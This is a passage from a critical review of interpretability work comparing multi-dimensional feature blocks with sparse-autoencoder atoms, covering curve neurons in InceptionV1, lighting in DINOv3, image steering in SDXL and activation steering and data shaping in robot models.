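The higher modes are real, but they look like another description of the bumps that Cammarata and colleagues measured in 2020. Fel and colleagues present them in their blog post as previously undocumented. If a neuron's response is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, its first four modes account for 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of its variance, close to the figures for the network. Moving the bump to another orientation doesn't change these shares, so a family of such neurons has the same ones.

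Fel and colleagues also use the second mode to explain why the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees, but a second mode doesn't imply such a repeat. For example, cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ equals 3 at 0 degrees and −1 at both 90 and 180, so it has a single large peak even though a third of its variance is in the second mode. Cammarata and colleagues also found weak responses on the opposite side of the circle in two earlier layers but not in 3b. If the block comes from 3b, like the neurons beside it, neurons in earlier layers can't take input from it.

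The modes also affect how we should interpret a block's rank. If the two directions in each mode have equal variance, the strongest direction in the curve block accounts for about 29% of the block's total variance, which gives a stable rank of 3.4. A single angle can therefore produce a stable rank in the range of two to four that Fel and colleagues report for DINOv3.

### Is one block a better account than many detectors?

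Fel and colleagues argue that the large number of curve atoms is an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. This is plausible for the atoms, since another SAE could divide the orientations in different places. It is less convincing for the neurons, which are part of the network. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, and the next layer has separate weights for each.

The hand-built curve neurons in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) also show that an account of the layer as many detectors can reproduce its behaviour, but they don't show how later layers use those detectors.

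The next layer, 4a, builds spirals, complex boundaries and the first three-dimensional shapes. One of its neurons responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, although it first looks like a detector of upward-facing curves. Such a neuron may need information about how a curve's orientation differs between positions.

A later layer could get orientation information from either the block or separate detectors. A weighted sum of the block's coordinates can approximate a response that peaks at any chosen orientation, much like the output of one detector. With only the first mode, this sum is always a cosine, which is positive for half the circle. Adding the second and third modes narrows the peak, which may help later layers pick out a particular orientation.

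Two experiments could test how 4a uses the curves. The weights into 4a are known, so researchers could check whether each of its neurons depends on a few detectors or on a broad combination of them. They could also replace the block's code for one orientation with its code for another, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether 4a responds as if the curve had rotated. Fel and colleagues describe their analysis up to this point as purely statistical.

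For now, the block seems the better summary of what the layer represents, because it shows one continuous variable with no gaps. The detectors are still the better starting point for tracing a computation through the weights. The block is one unit in place of the original family's ten neurons, but it uses more numbers because it has 16 coordinates.

### A moving sun in DINOv3

Researchers knew what to look for when they studied curves. Fel and colleagues then searched DINOv3 for blocks that represent lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, with a simulated sun that moved around each model and rose from 15 to 90 degrees above the horizon. They ranked the three-dimensional blocks of a Grassmannian BSF by how consistently each block's contribution varied with the lighting across all twelve models.

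One block tracks luminance, the amount of sunlight that reaches the object, and another tracks the volume of cast shadow. The norm of the first block follows the renderer's true luminance around the circle at every height of the sun. Both blocks fire on all twelve objects, so neither depends on one object's shape.

Fel and colleagues searched thousands of blocks for the best matches, then illustrated the chosen blocks with the same models they had used to choose them. Requiring a match on all twelve makes a coincidence less likely, but new objects, or photographs taken at different times of day, would be a stronger test. The search also doesn't show how much information about lighting is in other blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features on DINOv3 were spread over several blocks.

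It is also unclear whether the luminance block represents lighting or just brightness. More sunlight on an object makes its pixels brighter, so a block that responds to bright patches would give similar curves. Painting the object a darker colour under the same sun would distinguish between these explanations. Running the same search on a DINOv3 with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the pixels.

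Fel and colleagues say that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity, but they don't report searching an SAE's atoms in the same way. That search matters because their main result uses only the block's norm, and luminance is a single number, so one atom might track it as well as the norm does. The 32,000-atom SAE for DINOv2 did contain a group of atoms that respond to shadows and soft changes in light, so single directions can pick up lighting, although in that case it took several.

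A block's advantage would be clearer if its internal coordinates gave information that the norm lacks. Fel and colleagues say that position within the block is ordered by degree of illumination, which overlaps with the information in the norm. Predicting the sun's direction from the block's code, among patches of equal luminance, would make better use of the three dimensions.

### Changing images within one block

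Steering tests whether a model responds to a block, which neither the curve analysis nor the lighting search does. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on SDXL and found a 16-dimensional block for pretzels. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel, fixed the block to a value taken from real activations, and ran four diffusion steps. Each value produced a pretzel with the dough twisted or braided differently.

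In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues fitted a Kohonen map to the activations of a block. A Kohonen map is a flat grid of points fitted to data so that neighbours on the grid are also close together in the data. They then prompted SDXL for a hat, a man or a cup of coffee and generated one image for each point on the grid. The hat images vary in brim angle, crown shape and orientation, and the coffee images vary in milk pattern, spoon position and cup design. Neighbouring images tend to look alike, but Fel and colleagues say that the two axes of the grid have no clear meaning. A user can therefore browse the possible hats but can't change the brim angle alone.

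The images show that changing a block changes what SDXL draws, but not that the block alone contains the concept, because the prompt already specifies a pretzel. SDXL also draws different pretzels from different random seeds, so variety by itself is not surprising.

Fel and colleagues give pictures as evidence but no measurements, and they don't show the same edits with an SAE. They still say that SAE directions don't follow the curved set of activations inside a block. That is true of one atom, but a group of 16 atoms has as many coefficients as the block and might work about as well. A random 16-dimensional subspace would be another useful control. Researchers could copy the values of real pretzel activations into it in the same way to see whether the images vary just as smoothly.

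They would then need to measure how well the images still match the prompt, whether their quality falls, and whether neighbouring points on the grid give more similar images than distant ones. Fel and colleagues argue that moving within a block keeps the activation realistic, and regard this as evident from their assumptions. But a realistic value for one block may not fit with the rest of the activation, which stays the same.

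### Redirecting a robot

The robot study of October 2026, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, reports quantitative results, which the SDXL experiments lack. Its steering experiments edit MolmoAct2 using the same blocks of three and matched SAE that the study compares at equal numbers of coefficients.

Two objects lie at opposite ends of a table. The instruction names one, and the researchers try to make the robot reach for the other without changing the images or the words. They edit one of three places in the model:

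- the token for the object's name in layer 3, which affects what the robot looks for;
- 63 image tokens in layer 7, which affect where it perceives each object;
- the token in layer 23 from which the model reads out its action, which affects where the arm goes.

As a reference, they replace the activations with those from a run that targets the other object. If this moves the predicted end point of the arm by Δ_patch, and the edit moves it by Δ_steer, then

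recovery = 100 × (Δ_steer · Δ_patch) / ‖Δ_patch‖²

Suppose the replacement moves the end point 10 cm to the left, and the edit moves it 8 cm to the left and 3 cm up. Recovery is 80%, because the formula does not include the upward movement.

A greedy search adds the blocks or atoms that differ most between the two targets until recovery reaches 75%, and then drops any that it doesn't need. The researchers test the resulting set on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. The table also includes "Fisher" blocks, which train with a loss that gives more weight to errors that would change the robot's action:

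| Edited tokens | Method | Units | Coefficients | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | Blocks | 2.2 | 6.5 | 83.8% |
| Object name | Fisher blocks | 2.6 | 7.7 | 78.9% |
| Object name | SAE atoms | 3.5 | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image | Blocks | 20.4 | 61.2 | 84.6% |
| Image | Fisher blocks | 16.3 | 49.0 | 88.3% |
| Image | SAE atoms | 36.3 | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Action readout | Blocks | 1.0 | 3.0 | 99.7% |
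| Action readout | Fisher blocks | 1.1 | 3.2 | 83.9% |
| Action readout | SAE atoms | 1.0 | 1.0 | 98.2% |

The first two edits gave the mixed results in the earlier comparison. At the action readout, one atom has almost exactly the same effect as one block, perhaps because that edit adds a single fixed vector, which needs only one direction. The image edit, where the SAE did best, is the closest of the three to the vision models.

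These results concern only the first movement that the model predicts. The researchers also let the robot act, with the edit in place for the whole attempt. The instruction was to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and a trial succeeded if the robot put the *other* object in the basket. They edited only the object's name, and randomised the positions of the objects and basket in every trial:

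| Instruction → target of the edit | SAE atoms | Successes with SAE | Blocks | Successes with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple → banana | 2 | 7 of 10 | 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Banana → apple | 2 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
| Cable → bowl | 3 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Bowl → cable | 2 | 9 of 10 | 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Towel → mouse | 4 | 4 of 10 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Mouse → towel | 2 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 |

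Overall, blocks succeeded in 93.3% of trials and the SAE in 75.0%. The robot reached for the intended object in every trial with blocks and in 88.3% with the SAE. This is the best evidence so far that blocks can give better control than single directions. Blocks did better in all six rows, which would happen one time in 64 if each method were equally likely to win each row.

However, all ten trials in each row use the same edit, so the experiment compares six edits, not sixty. The towel-to-mouse row also accounts for four of the SAE's seven failures to reach for the right object. There, both methods edit four units, which gives the blocks 12 coefficients and the SAE four. Letting the SAE use as many coefficients as the blocks would show whether grouping them is what helps.

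The researchers also used a block to change what a robot learns. In π₀.₅, another robot model, one block tends to fire when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. It fired at 56 of 81 recoveries they had labelled and at none of 25 successful grasps. They used the block to find similar moments in a large set of demonstrations, then fine-tuned the model without training it on the actions at those moments, about 1.4% of the total.

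To test the result, the researchers closed the gripper before the robot could grasp an object and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average over 15 trials rose from 3.1 seconds to 12.9, while the robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. When they instead selected moments with a single direction, the difference between average activations during recovery and at other times, the delay rose only to 5.0 seconds and success on ordinary trials fell to 65%. That direction came from a small set of labelled examples and from activations averaged over all tokens, so it is a weaker comparison than an SAE atom would be. The researchers found several atoms that each cover part of the recovery block, but did not use them to select training data.
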